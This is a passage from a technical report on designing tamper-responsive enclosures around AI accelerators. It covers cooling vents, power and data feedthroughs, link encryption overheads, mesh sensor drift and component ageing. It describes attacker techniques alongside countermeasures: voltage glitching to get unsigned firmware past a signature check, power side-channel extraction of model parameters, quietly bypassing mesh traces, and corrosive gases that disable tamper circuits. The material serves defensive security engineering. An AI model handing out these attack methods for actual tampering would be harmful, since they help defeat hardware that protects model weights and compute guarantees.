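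The surface can also help defend against an attacker who has an exact replica of the enclosure. Such an attacker could work out how a tool changes the signal and transmit a second signal that cancels the change. If the surface keeps switching between secret settings, the attacker doesn't know what to cancel. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues simulated this attack, and favored the attacker by assuming it could feed the signal straight into the receiver. In a 320 MHz band, fewer than 10% of insertions went undetected.

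It may be simpler to put the fan outside the boundary, behind a honeycomb panel. By the standard formula for waves too long to travel down a tube, 3 mm cells 12 mm deep weaken the radio signal by more than 100 decibels, so the antennas could hardly detect blades moving beyond the panel. The panel would also make it harder to send a cancelling signal in through the vent, and a technician could replace the fan without opening the enclosure. The airflow could still shake loose cables inside, so the builder would have to fix them down. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement.

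When the fans are outside the enclosure, their owner can stop or reverse them. The chip has to cut its power if that happens, as it does when coolant stops flowing.

### What else comes in with the air

Over years, dust that enters through a vent settles on the circuit boards, which worsens the cooling and may slowly alter the radio measurements. Staat and colleagues suggest periodically updating the reference to allow for ageing, but they warn that this could open new ways to attack, since an intruder might make changes gradually enough for the system to accept them.

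A hostile owner could also add something to the air, such as a corrosive gas or a conductive mist, to disable the tamper circuit before it can act. Götte and Scheuermann say the alarm circuit has to tolerate or detect gases and liquids. A waterproof coating over the boards would help. The designer could also seal the monitor, its battery and the parts that disable the chip in a small, separate resin-filled box, which is possible because these parts produce almost no heat. The accelerator's board would remain exposed to the air. With the finned wall, outside air never reaches the electronics, so the owner would have to break the sensor film before anything in the air could do harm.

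## Power and data connections through the wall

An accelerator also needs electricity and a way to exchange data with other chips. Electricity and signals travel through solid metal, whereas coolant and air flow through hollow passages that a tool could follow. If resin or circuit board fills the space around a wire, no gap remains, so the concern about tools entering through openings hardly applies.

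Wires create a different problem because an attacker can use them to get information out and push unwanted voltages in. The current a chip draws varies with what the chip is doing, so someone measuring it from outside can learn about the work inside. Götte and Scheuermann count the power and data connections among the few weak spots left on an HSM wrapped in a mesh.

### A kilowatt at 54 volts

AI servers commonly supply their accelerators at about 54 V. At that voltage, a one-kilowatt chip draws 18.5 A, which a copper wire 2.2 mm thick carries at a modest 5 A per square millimetre. The supply and return wires together take up 7.4 mm² of the wall, less than a sixth of the area of the two coolant tubes for the same chip. A 2,300 W chip draws 43 A and needs wires about 3.3 mm thick at the same current density.

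The processor can't use 54 V directly because its cores run below 1 V. At 0.8 V, a kilowatt requires 1,250 A. Carrying that through the wall at the same current density would take two copper bars, each 16 mm square. A tenth of a milliohm of resistance in that path would lower the voltage by 0.125 V, nearly a sixth of the supply, and give off 156 W of heat. The processor's current can also jump by hundreds of amps within microseconds, faster than the current in a long conductor can change. Server makers therefore mount voltage converters within a few centimetres of the chip, and the enclosure has to contain them.

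Converters typically turn about a tenth of the power into heat, so roughly 900 W of each kilowatt that crosses the wall reaches the chip. The other 100 W is more than four times the heat of an entire IBM security card, so the converters need their own path to the coolant.

A boundary drawn tightly around the chip package would leave the converters outside. The core current would cross the boundary through the circuit board, in small plated holes called vias. If each via carries 1 A, delivering 900 W at 0.8 V takes about 2,250 vias for supply and return. Spread over 25 cm², the vias would be about 1 mm apart, and the sensor traces in the board would have to run between them. About four of the fine lines that Busby and colleagues propose would fit in each gap, so the layout seems possible. However, the owner could measure and disturb the core supply directly from the underside of the board.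 A boundary that includes the converters exposes only the 54 V feed.

### Reading activity from power use

*Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, a 2025 survey, lists attacks on AI hardware that recover a model's parameters or input data from power measurements. One attack, done in simulation, modelled the power an accelerator uses for multiplications, additions and register accesses, then extracted secret parameters by applying two standard statistical attacks to the traces. A large GPU should be a harder target because it performs many thousands of operations at once, each contributing a tiny part of the total current. That makes the attack slower, but an owner with months to work could average many measurements.

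Götte and Scheuermann recommend placing filters just inside the mesh, where the power and network connections come through. A power filter combines a coil, which resists rapid changes in current, with a capacitor that supplies those changes locally. Higher loads need a larger coil because the energy it stores rises with the square of the current. IBM's 4769 draws at most 1.7 A from its 12-volt supply, and a coil of the same inductance carrying 18.5 A would have to store about 120 times as much energy.

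The filter is still small. A 10 µH coil and a 1 mF capacitor would let through changes slower than about 1.6 kHz and, in the ideal case, weaken those at 100 kHz by a factor of about 4,000. This weakening should hide individual operations.

Slow changes in power draw are much harder to hide. Suppose the chip alternates between 500 W while it exchanges data and 1,000 W while it calculates. To hold the feed at a steady 750 W, an energy store inside the enclosure has to absorb or supply 250 W throughout each phase. A capacitor bank whose voltage can fall from 54 V to 44 V delivers 490 J per farad. Phases of a tenth of a second therefore require five 10 mF capacitors, each about the size of a small drinks can, and phases of one second require about fifty. NVIDIA builds capacitors into its Vera Rubin racks to smooth steep load swings, but these lie outside an enclosure around a single accelerator,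 so the owner could measure the current between them and the enclosure.

Whether the slow pattern in power draw matters depends on who is attacking. An owner who has promised to limit its own training already knows what the chip is doing, and Petrie and Aarne list power consumption among the signals that could help a guarantee processor check a workload. The guarantee processor's secret keys still need protecting from that owner. The processor draws a few watts at most, so it can have its own converter and a filter about as small as a security card's.

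The slow pattern matters more when the model belongs to someone other than the data centre's operator. It could reveal how long the model takes to handle each request and perhaps something of its structure, though recovering the weights from it seems very unlikely. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard meant to protect models against the most capable states, lists power conditioning among its measures for the building. This helps against outsiders but not against the operator.

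### Disturbing the supply

A brief, well-timed change in the supply voltage can make a chip miscalculate. Petrie and Aarne describe its most common use against firmware, the low-level software built into a device. A chip normally checks a cryptographic signature before it runs new firmware, but if the chip is unprotected, a disturbance during the check can let unauthorised firmware through. An attacker could then replace the guarantee logic without touching the mesh.

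The published countermeasure is a sensor that detects voltage glitches. Converters inside the boundary also help, because a disturbance on the 54 V feed has to pass through the filter and at least one stage of regulation before it reaches the cores. Maintaining 1 kW through a complete interruption of one millisecond takes only 1 J, or about 2 mF of the capacitors described above. An interruption lasting a full 20-millisecond mains cycle takes at least ten times as much, so stopping the chip makes more sense.

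Changes in the chip's own load complicate voltage monitoring. If the cable to the enclosure has an inductance of 1 µH and the current rises by 9 A in 10 microseconds, the voltage at the enclosure dips by 0.9 V even without an attack. The designer can avoid much of this noise by monitoring the low-voltage supply of the guarantee processor, where the load is small and steady. When that supply leaves its normal range, the safest first response is to reset the processor and hold it in reset until the voltage settles, because permanently disabling it would mean treating a faulty power supply as an attack.

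An owner could also apply a voltage far above 54 V, hoping to destroy the tamper monitor before it can act. Surge clamps and a fast switch at the feed would limit the damage. The monitor should run from its own battery, connected to the main supply only through a small isolated charger. Data lines need similar protection because they are another electrical route in.

### Cutting the power

When the mains supply stops, a battery has to keep the sensors running but not the accelerator, so its size depends on how much power the sensors draw. A simple mesh monitor drawing 100 µW uses about 9 Wh in ten years, roughly the capacity of one AA-size lithium cell. A more elaborate system that averages 10 mW, perhaps with dozens of mesh zones and an occasional radio measurement, uses 88 Wh a year, close to the capacity of a large laptop battery. A replaceable battery needs its own protected compartment.

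Petrie and Aarne allow the battery to sit inside or outside the enclosure. An outside battery is easier to replace, but the owner can disconnect it. The enclosure would then need an internal energy reserve large enough to trigger the tamper response when both the main supply and the battery are cut off.

The accelerator does affect how much energy the tamper response must store. Erasing a key takes almost no energy, but the accelerator's memory may hold a whole model. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips beside the processor, which NVIDIA says it can access at 22 TB/s. Overwriting all of it at that speed takes 13 milliseconds. If the chip draws 2,300 W during the overwrite, it uses 30 J, the energy stored in six of the 10 mF capacitors. A small lithium cell stores far more than 30 J but can't deliver it at two kilowatts, so the capacitors must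 be charged whenever the memory holds anything secret.

### Taking data through the mesh

In IBM's film-wrapped design, the data cable leaves between two overlapping edges of the film. Götte and Scheuermann note a related weakness in HSMs that clamp a circuit board between two halves of a casing, where a fine needle can slip between the lid and the board. Bonding the cover to a board with buried sensors, as Busby and colleagues describe, closes that gap. The signals leave through copper traces inside the board, with sensor layers above and below them, so an intruder would have to cut sideways through solid board to follow them.

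This works well for a security card, which exchanges little data. A plug-in card with four lanes of PCI Express, the standard connection between a computer's CPU and its other devices, needs only eight pairs of data wires. A Rubin GPU exchanges up to 3.6 TB/s with other GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection. If each pair carries 200 Gb/s, this bandwidth requires 144 pairs, or 288 wires, not counting the links to the CPU and the network.

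With the pairs a millimetre apart on four layers of the board, the exit would be 36 mm wide. The wires are so thin that they would conduct less than a watt of heat through the wall. Columns of vias between the pairs can connect the upper and lower sensor layers, leaving gaps of well under a millimetre.

Signal loss limits how far the traces can run between the sensor layers. At 200 Gb/s, a good board material weakens the signal by a little under one decibel per centimetre, so a 5 cm detour would weaken it by about 4 dB, a loss of 60% of its power. That is a tenth of the total loss that long-reach links commonly tolerate, which is around 40 dB. If the link has no margin left, the designer has to add retimers, chips that receive the signal and send out a fresh copy. At an assumed 5 picojoules per bit, retimers for 3.6 TB/s would add about 144 W of heat inside the enclosure.

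### Encrypting the links or enclosing the chips they connect

An attacker can tap any wire outside the boundary. The designer can encrypt everything that leaves, or draw the boundary widely enough to keep the fastest links inside. The table shows how much data would cross the boundary in each case, calculated from NVIDIA's bandwidth figures for Rubin and again assuming 200 Gb/s per pair. The first row leaves out the links to the CPU and the network, and the second assumes that the host CPU is inside the boundary.

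| Boundary around | Main traffic crossing it | Total | Wire pairs per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | NVLink | 3.6 TB/s | 144 |
| Eight-GPU server | Network | 1.6 TB/s | 8 |
| 72-GPU rack | Network | 28.8 TB/s | 16 |

An enclosure around a whole server or rack makes the connections far simpler, since ordinary network hardware can encrypt the data that still crosses the wall. Petrie and Aarne note that network cards with built-in encryption already handle up to 800 Gb/s. But an attacker who breaks into the enclosure reaches every chip in it.

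Designers can also make the data connection deliberately slow. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on the bandwidth leaving the isolated areas that hold model weights, so that a thief who got past every other defence would still need a long time to copy them out. At 1 MB/s, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than eleven days. The same connection could carry text answers to about 2,500 users at once, at 100 tokens a second each and four bytes per token. The limit suits a model that fits inside a single enclosure, but it would hinder training across many enclosures, which needs fast links.

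Encryption allows smaller enclosures and can also control which chips work together. In Petrie and Aarne's proposed protocol, each guarantee processor generates a key for the data it sends and shares that key only with approved devices, so an unapproved accelerator can't read the data. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using encrypted connections in this way to verify or limit how many accelerators a developer has linked. The protocol gives every recipient of a chip's data the same key, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. Someone who breaks one enclosure could therefore read the data that other chips send to it and forge messages from those chips, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that devices occasionally sign their messages with a private key that they never share.

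Some of the switches between the chips add up partial results from many GPUs as the data passes through, which reduces traffic. They can't do this on encrypted data, so Petrie and Aarne would give the switches the same protection as the accelerators. Otherwise the GPUs would have to do the adding themselves and send more data over the links.

Guarding the cable is another option. Götte and Scheuermann cite a 1988 patent for a conduit filled with pressurised gas, in which a loss of pressure reveals that someone has opened it. Such a conduit could join two nearby enclosures but would be awkward for thousands of links.

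### What current accelerators encrypt

NVIDIA sells link encryption as part of confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep a customer's data and models secret from the machine's operator and operating system. The GPU also produces signed evidence of its identity and firmware, which the customer can check before sending it any secrets.

NVIDIA has protected more of these data connections with each generation. Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, encrypts the connection between CPU and GPU, but NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption from its eight-GPU mode to improve performance. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, an NVIDIA article, describes NVLink encryption across up to eight Blackwell GPUs. Vera Rubin extends the protected area to all 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a rack and the links between them.

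This encryption does not cover the GPU's memory (HBM). According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing theft of models from GPUs, the hardware controls which software may read HBM but stores the weights there unencrypted, because a running model reads them constantly and encryption would slow it too much. Petrie and Aarne estimated that encrypting all HBM traffic on an H100, a Hopper GPU, would take about 11% of its computing power, compared with about 3% for NVLink traffic.

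Those estimates assume that the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units do the encryption, at about 75 operations per byte. But at that rate, encrypting Rubin's NVLink traffic would take 270 trillion operations a second, slightly more than the 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second that NVIDIA lists for the entire chip. Encryption at these speeds therefore needs dedicated circuits.

Because the memory is unencrypted, link encryption can replace an enclosure around the cables but not one around the chip package. Semiconductor Engineering's *Confidential Computing To Secure AI Workloads* calls directly probing HBM impractical, which is reasonable for ordinary attackers but less reassuring for a state with months of access. Thiergart and colleagues want both encrypted links and tamper protection for the processor cores and memory, and they note that commercial confidential computing excludes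 physical attacks from its threat model.

An encrypted link is also only as secure as the device at its other end. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on the security features of the CPU. Semiconductor Engineering cites two attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, as evidence that someone with access to a machine's memory connections can extract secrets from confidential-computing systems. A well-protected GPU is therefore still vulnerable if it trusts an unprotected CPU. The enclosure could include the CPU and its memory, or the accelerator could control its own isolation. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the user does not have to trust the CPU.

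### What link encryption costs in speed

Measurements from 2026 found performance losses from confidential computing ranging from almost nothing to about a third. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on the same B200 server with confidential computing on and off. Encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by 11 to 18%, depending on how the GPU moved the data. A small write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Well-configured inference lost 1 to 3% of throughput, because the GPUs spent little time waiting for one another. Training on eight GPUs, which requires them to exchange data constantly, lost 10 to 13%.

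Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found similar bandwidth losses but larger slowdowns in training. On eight B300s, another Blackwell GPU, training slowed by 21% when it updated the whole model and by 30% when it updated only a small set of added weights. The second method does less arithmetic per step, so the fixed communication overhead takes up a larger share of the time. They ran each training test once per setting and used different software from Asad and Grunseid, so the difference between the two studies' results is not surprising.

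In their comparison, each exchange between Hopper GPUs took 9 to 13 microseconds longer with the protection on, although Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink. Blackwell does encrypt it, and its delay was 10 to 15 microseconds. Most of the delay therefore comes from something other than encryption, probably the secure firmware that sets up each transfer. Enclosure designers could reasonably hope for faster firmware in later generations.

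Protecting the connection between CPU and GPU slows many inference workloads more than protecting NVLink does. On Blackwell, data normally passes through a shared staging area called a bounce buffer, where the CPU encrypts it in software before the GPU fetches it. Verma and Drean measured 4 to 11 GB/s over the usual fast transfer route with protection, compared with 56 GB/s without. Protection also delays every command to the GPU, by at least 12 microseconds in Asad and Grunseid's tests.

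Software that sends the GPU many small commands slows down the most. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 35 to 39% on a single GPU with an unmodified inference program, and less than 1% after changes that bundled the commands and moved a blocking step so that it no longer held up other work. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that inference lost 13 to 27% of its throughput while the GPU's arithmetic ran at 99.8% of normal speed. With tuned software on the B300, NVIDIA reports throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5%, so its headline claim of up to 98% of normal performance describes the favourable end of that range.

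Encryption built into the PCI Express link would remove the bounce buffer, because the GPU could exchange data directly with the CPU's protected memory (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them all have to support this encryption.

The throughput lost to encryption affects where to draw the enclosure boundary. An owner who mostly runs inference with tuned software could enclose each accelerator separately and lose a few percent of throughput. For large training runs, the loss is at least a tenth on current evidence, which favors putting at least the GPUs that communicate most inside one enclosure. Asad and Grunseid found the same effect on a smaller scale, where splitting a model across four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the loss from encryption and kept 94% of the throughput.

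### Light instead of copper

Optical fibre would remove the electrical problems of a data feedthrough. Glass doesn't conduct electricity, so it can't carry the chip's power fluctuations out or a voltage surge in. The fibre therefore doesn't need a low-pass filter, which would destroy a 200 Gb/s electrical signal. A fibre with its coating is about a quarter of a millimetre thick, and the sensor traces can pass on either side of it. Pulling the fibre out would leave a hole about as small as those in the perforated coolant plate.

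The enclosure has to contain the parts that convert electrical signals to light and back, and these give off heat. A typical plug-in optical module carries 800 Gb/s in each direction and uses about 15 W. A Rubin GPU's full NVLink traffic would need 18 modules, which would use 270 W, more than its power converters lose. Optics built into the chip package could use perhaps a third as much power. The network links in the table would need at most two modules, or 30 W, per GPU, so fibre already suits an enclosure around a server or a rack.

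Data sent over fibre still needs encryption, because someone outside can bend the fibre slightly and read the light that escapes, or cut it and insert equipment. The kilowatt of power still has to arrive by copper, because converting that much laser light back into electricity would waste roughly half of it as heat inside the enclosure. An enclosure with fibre data links would therefore still have two power wires through its wall, with the filter, the voltage sensors and the battery behind them.

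## Keeping sensors reliable beside a hot, changing load

A tamper sensor has to detect a hole a fraction of a millimetre wide without reacting to the heat, flexing and vibration of the machine beside it. This is fairly easy on a security card, which draws about 20 W and warms slowly. An accelerator's power can fall by hundreds of watts within milliseconds and return just as quickly, and any sensor near the chip warms and cools with it.

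The swings are worst in training, when thousands of accelerators repeatedly calculate in step and then pause together to exchange results. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an NVIDIA H100's power drops by 80% almost instantly at such a pause. Pauses come every few seconds, and in the power trace used for testing, the deepest dips came about every 22 seconds.

Suppose a ceramic sensor plate between a 1 kW chip and its cold plate runs 20 degrees above the coolant at full power. By a rough calculation, an 80% drop in power cools the plate by 16 degrees. The plate, the chip and the cold plate's thin copper base together release only about 25 J for each degree they cool, so the plate's temperature at first falls by about 30 degrees a second and settles within two seconds.

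Data-centre operators already want to smooth these swings because they can destabilise the power grid, but not every method helps the sensor. *EasyRider* puts coils, capacitors and batteries between the rack and the grid, so the grid's load changes gradually but the chips' power still jumps. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that gives the GPUs extra work during the pauses. This work draws up to 800 W, and in a large training cluster it eliminated the pulses completely. It would also steady the chip's temperature, but if pauses take up a fifth of the time, filling them raises a 1 kW chip's average power from 840 W to 1,000 W.

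### Separating a bypass from a temperature change

In Götte and Scheuermann's example, bypassing a 5 by 5 mm patch of a 10 by 10 cm mesh lowers the mesh's resistance by only 0.25%. Detecting this requires a precise measurement and a mesh whose resistance changes little with temperature.

Copper's resistance rises by about 0.39% per degree, so cooling the mesh by just 0.64 degrees lowers its resistance as much as bypassing the patch does. The 16-degree swing changes it by 6.2%, which is 25 times the change from the bypass. Drift can also hide an attack, because warming the mesh by 0.64 degrees during a bypass cancels the drop in resistance.

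Fixed alarm limits therefore work only for gross damage. Thales' *Mesh Sensor*, a circuit block that chipmakers can add to their designs, compares the resistance of up to 16 traces with a low and a high threshold. It detects a change within 100 microseconds, typically draws less than 4 µA, and works from −40°C to 125°C, so the monitoring electronics can tolerate the heat. But the resistance of a copper mesh changes by about 16% between 45°C and 85°C, so a mesh that may run anywhere in that range needs thresholds at least that far apart. The circuit would detect a cut trace immediately but miss the 0.25% bypass.

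The designer could measure the temperature and correct for it. An error of 0.1 degree would leave only 0.04% of drift, but a thermometer measures one spot, while the mesh covers both the hot spots and the cooler edges of the chip. A second trace of the same metal, following the same path, is a better reference. If *s* is the share of a trace that an attacker has bypassed and *ΔT* is the temperature change, each trace has the resistance

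R = R₀ × (1 + 0.0039 × ΔT) × (1 − s)

When both traces are at the same temperature, dividing one resistance by the other cancels the effect of temperature, but a bypass still changes the ratio. Passing the same current through both traces also cancels drift in the current source.

The reference trace should lie directly beneath the sensing layer, where a tool from outside reaches it last. If the two traces ran side by side in the same layer, a patch that shorted one would short the other equally, and the ratio would stay the same. In aluminium nitride, two layers 0.1 mm apart differ in temperature by about 0.24 degrees when a kilowatt flows through 25 cm². An 80% drop in power changes that difference by 0.19 degrees, which shifts the ratio by 0.07%, less than a third of the signal. The monitor can correct most of this shift because the temperature difference is proportional to the power.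 The reference trace also serves as a thermometer for the area it covers.

The third remedy is to use constantan, a copper-nickel alloy whose resistance changes by only about 0.003% per degree. The table compares the options for the 16-degree swing, using typical handbook values.

| Sensor trace | Drift per degree | Drift over the swing | Multiple of the 0.25% signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten, uncorrected | 0.45% | 7.2% | 29 |
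| Copper, uncorrected | 0.39% | 6.2% | 25 |
| Nichrome film | 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.6 |
| Copper with a reference layer 0.1 mm below | | 0.07% | 0.3 |
| Constantan | 0.003% | 0.05% | 0.2 |

Makers fire aluminium nitride at around 1,800°C, which would melt constantan, so the traces inside a fired plate are normally tungsten and need a reference layer. Makers can deposit constantan or nichrome on the plate's surface after firing, but those traces need a covering.

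Constantan's resistance also changes when it stretches, which is why strain gauge makers use it. Bending that stretches a trace by 0.05% raises its resistance by about 0.1%, and a flat wall around a pressurised coolant loop could bend that much when the pressure changes. A reference layer on the same side of the wall stretches almost equally, so the ratio cancels most of this change too. Vibration from pumps and fans reverses many times a second, so the monitor can remove its effect by averaging readings over about a tenth of a second.

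Averaging readings is too slow to catch an attacker who drills through the mesh, but drilling cuts traces, which produces a signal large enough to detect without averaging. Bypassing a patch of mesh without cutting anything is slow, delicate work, which leaves time to average. An enclosure can therefore use two circuits on the same mesh, a fast one with wide limits to detect cuts and shorts, and a slower, more precise one to detect bypasses.

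A smaller mesh makes the problem easier. The same 25 mm² patch is 1% of a 25 cm² plate over a chip, which is equivalent to 2.6 degrees of copper drift, compared with 0.64 degrees for a 100 cm² mesh. Dividing the 100 cm² mesh into 30 zones makes the patch 7.5% of its zone, equivalent to 19 degrees of drift, so a large mesh with many zones can be less sensitive to heat than a small undivided one.

### Fingerprints that allow for temperature

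This problem is harder for enclosures that derive a key from their own mesh, because they must reproduce exactly the same key at each start even though the mesh readings vary with noise and temperature. They use an error-correcting code to remove small differences in the readings. The code must correct enough variation for an intact enclosure to start on a hot day, but not so much that it also corrects the changes caused by a drill.

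Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, compared the sizes of these two effects. The enclosure has two layers of 16 copper electrodes, each 0.1 mm wide, separated by polyimide. The electrodes cross at 256 points, and subtracting the capacitances in pairs gives 128 readings. Variations in electrode thickness still shift whole groups of readings, so a further step subtracts each group's average. Random measurement noise is about 1.7 femtofarads (fF), while the readings vary by about 30 fF, which makes each sheet unique.

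After this correction for group averages, warming the sheet from 20°C to 60°C still shifted most readings by up to about 10 fF and the worst by 20 fF. Heat widened the spread of the readings by 2.8 fF. Drilling a 0.3 mm hole widened it by 10.5 fF, down from 44 fF without the correction but still nearly four times the effect of heat.

Garb and colleagues then designed a code for that gap, based on the theory of wiretapping. In that theory, the intended receiver gets a message with few errors and an eavesdropper gets it with more, and codes exist that only the receiver can decode. In their version, the intact enclosure at any normal temperature is the receiver, and the drilled enclosure is the eavesdropper. In simulation, the code recovered a 306-bit secret from an intact enclosure, while an attacker who had drilled it would still have had to guess the equivalent of 100 bits.

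The evidence supports putting the sensor on an outer wall more than on the hot side of a chip. Garb and colleagues tested a temperature range that includes a wall beside the coolant, at 45 to 55°C, but not a sensor plate running 20 degrees above its coolant. They also expect the readings to vary more at higher temperatures. Their wrap-around version is about 0.3 mm thick, close to the 250 µm sensor that would add 18 degrees in a liquid-to-liquid exchanger at a kilowatt. A full set of readings takes 50 milliseconds, so the sheet would also need a faster circuit to detect cuts.

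Time-domain reflectometry provides another kind of fingerprint. A circuit sends a sharp electrical pulse down the mesh and records the reflections from its bends and irregularities. A cut, a probe or a soldered bridge adds another reflection. In *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*, Götte and Scheuermann (2026) built such a circuit from less than €10 of standard parts. It resolves times shorter than 200 picoseconds, which they call a 25-fold improvement on earlier work. A signal in a circuit board travels about 3 cm in that time. Because the pulse has to travel out and back, the circuit can separate features about 1.5 cm apart along a trace.

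Götte and Scheuermann tested four-layer circuit boards, each carrying four meshes, by plugging them into a measuring board built around an ordinary microcontroller. They made about 120 specimens. A simple classifier detected every attack they tried, including micro-soldering and contact with an oscilloscope probe. A resistance measurement would probably miss the probe, because touching a trace hardly changes its resistance.

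According to Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026), the circuit also registers temperature changes, and it triggers the tamper response only after enough successive readings deviate. In principle, software could distinguish warming from probing, because warming gradually alters the whole pattern of echoes while a probe adds an echo at a single point. A test beside an accelerator whose temperature changes by 16 degrees every few seconds would show how well this works. Circuit-board material conducts heat about as poorly as resin, so these meshes belong on the walls that carry no heat. A reflectometer could also monitor traces in a ceramic plate, though the plate would need a separate reference pattern for each load.

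Repeating a reading helps against random noise but not against drift. If noise pushes one reading in a hundred over the limit, ten in a row will almost never be over by chance, and a circuit that takes a reading every 100 microseconds can check ten within a millisecond. But if a mesh reads wrong because it is 16 degrees cooler than its reference, all ten readings will be wrong. Other sensors an enclosure might use have the same problem. Heat shifts the pressure reading of a boiling fluid, and a running fan can set off a radio sensor however many readings it takes.

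### When temperature or voltage is itself the alarm

Secure modules monitor temperature and voltage directly, because an attacker can use cold, heat or excess voltage to defeat the other defences. Their sensors have to distinguish an attack from a hot day or a poor power supply.

IBM's 4769 card has two levels of response to abnormal temperature and voltage, according to its security policy (IBM, 2023). Below 0°C or above 83°C, the card holds itself in reset until conditions improve and keeps its secrets. Below −38°C or above 90°C, it erases its memory in less than a millisecond and never works again. A temperature change that is too fast also triggers the permanent response. On the 5-volt supply, the card resets below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V and erases itself above 6.28 V.

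The tamper-responsive technology in IBM's 4769 could work in a Vera Rubin rack, where coolant enters at 45°C, even though IBM limits the card to air at 5 to 40°C. That limit applies to the air around the card, and the card's own heat raises the temperature inside. A monitor that resets at 83°C would have a 38-degree margin beside 45°C coolant, but next to a chip at 85°C it would stay in reset permanently and be only 5 degrees from destroying its keys. The monitor, its battery and the temperature sensor that can trigger permanent erasure should therefore sit near the incoming coolant, and a separate sensor at the chip should have a limit above the chip's shutdown temperature.

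The gap between the reset and erasure temperatures also has to be wider. IBM's limits are 7 degrees apart, but each can be off by 2 degrees, so the real gap may be only 3, which is ample for a card that warms slowly. If coolant stops flowing to a 1 kW chip, the cold plate can warm by 2 or 3 degrees a second and could cross that gap in about a second. Halting the chip at the reset limit stops most of the heat, but some of the heat already produced still spreads outwards.

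The rate-of-change alarm needs the biggest change. Petrie and Aarne include the rate of temperature change among the things an enclosure should sense, and on a security card a sudden change suggests that someone is chilling or heating it. On the sensor plate, 30 degrees a second is normal whenever the accelerator pauses. A useful alarm would compare the measured temperature with the one that the chip's power implies:

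difference = T(plate) − T(coolant) − P × R

Here *P* is the chip's power and *R* is the thermal resistance between plate and coolant, 0.02 K/W in the example above. The monitor has to delay the power reading by about half a second, because the plate takes that long to respond. It then raises an alarm if the plate cools by 16 degrees at constant power, but not if the plate cools by that much when the power falls by 800 W.

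The monitor needs its own power and temperature sensors. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) notes that nvidia-smi, the standard reporting tool for GPUs, samples far too slowly to capture rapid load changes and underreports the peaks. The review also reports that Open Compute Project specifications require AI rack supplies to stay within about 3% of nominal voltage during sudden load steps, and warns that this becomes harder as the steps approach the chip's full power. IBM's lower limit of 4.76 V is 4.8% below nominal, so a similar limit on an accelerator would leave less than two percentage points of margin. Crossing it should cause a reset at most, as it does on the 4769.

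Transport may limit the permitted temperature range more than operation does. IBM allows the 4769 to be shipped at temperatures down to −34°C. A sealed enclosure filled with ordinary 25% glycol coolant would start to freeze at about −10°C, and the expanding ice could break the sensor wall long before any temperature alarm went off. The manufacturer would have to use more glycol, which cools less well, or heat the shipping box.

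### Adhesives, foils and batteries

Slow changes are harder to test because they take years. By a common rule of thumb, chemical ageing roughly doubles in speed for every 10°C rise, so a part at 55°C ages about eight times as fast as one at 25°C, and a part at 75°C about thirty times as fast.

The battery is the part most certain to fail. A lithium cell loses about 1% of its charge a year at room temperature, even when unused. If that rate doubles with every 10°C, the cell would lose 8% a year at 55°C, or more than half its charge in ten years, and nearly a third a year at 75°C. GE Fanuc's *Series 90-30 PLC Installation and Hardware Manual* (1999), for an industrial controller, calls yearly replacement of the backup battery a good rule of thumb, but says its life can't be predicted precisely because it depends on temperature and use. The battery would be better placed near the incoming coolant,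 which can keep it 20°C cooler than it would be beside the chip.

IBM's 4769 card erases itself when its battery falls to about 2.4 V, just as it does after an intrusion. The card warns when the battery falls below 2.75 V, and technicians can change the batteries safely by powering the card over USB while they work. If 100,000 enclosures need new batteries every five years, staff make 20,000 changes a year, and an error in one change out of a thousand disables 20 accelerators a year. Two batteries, each able to run the monitor alone, would make an error less likely to disable an accelerator. Enclosures that derive their key from the mesh, which O'Gara and colleagues discuss as an alternative to battery-powered monitoring, need no battery changes.

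The capacitors that power the tamper response age too. Makers of electrolytic capacitors use the same 10-degree rule, so one rated for 5,000 hours at 105°C should last about 18 years at 55°C but less than five at 75°C. When a capacitor is worn, the sensor still detects an intrusion, but too little energy remains to overwrite the memory. The monitor should measure the capacitors regularly and signal that service is due while they still have enough margin.

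The adhesive may limit the life of the sensor film more than the film itself does. Polyimide withstands well over 100°C, but many epoxies that harden at room temperature soften at around 60°C. A glue that holds a film firmly on a security card could therefore let it creep on a plate at 65°C, which would shift the readings and make it easier to lift the film intact. Oven-cured epoxies stay hard at much higher temperatures. Moisture also affects the film slowly, because polyimide absorbs water, which raises its capacitance. Garb and colleagues list both humidity and temperature among the conditions that alter their readings.

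Repeated heating and cooling strains every joint. One deep dip every 22 seconds is 1.4 million cycles a year. With each 16-degree swing, a copper cold plate 5 cm wide grows or shrinks about 10 µm more than an aluminium nitride sensor plate, so a rigid joint between them would shear by up to 5 µm at each edge, 14 million times in ten years. Solder is likely to crack, while grease can slide. Aluminium nitride and silicon differ by only about 1.5 µm. These figures suggest soldering the sensor plate to the chip and using grease under the removable cold plate, where a technician can renew it.

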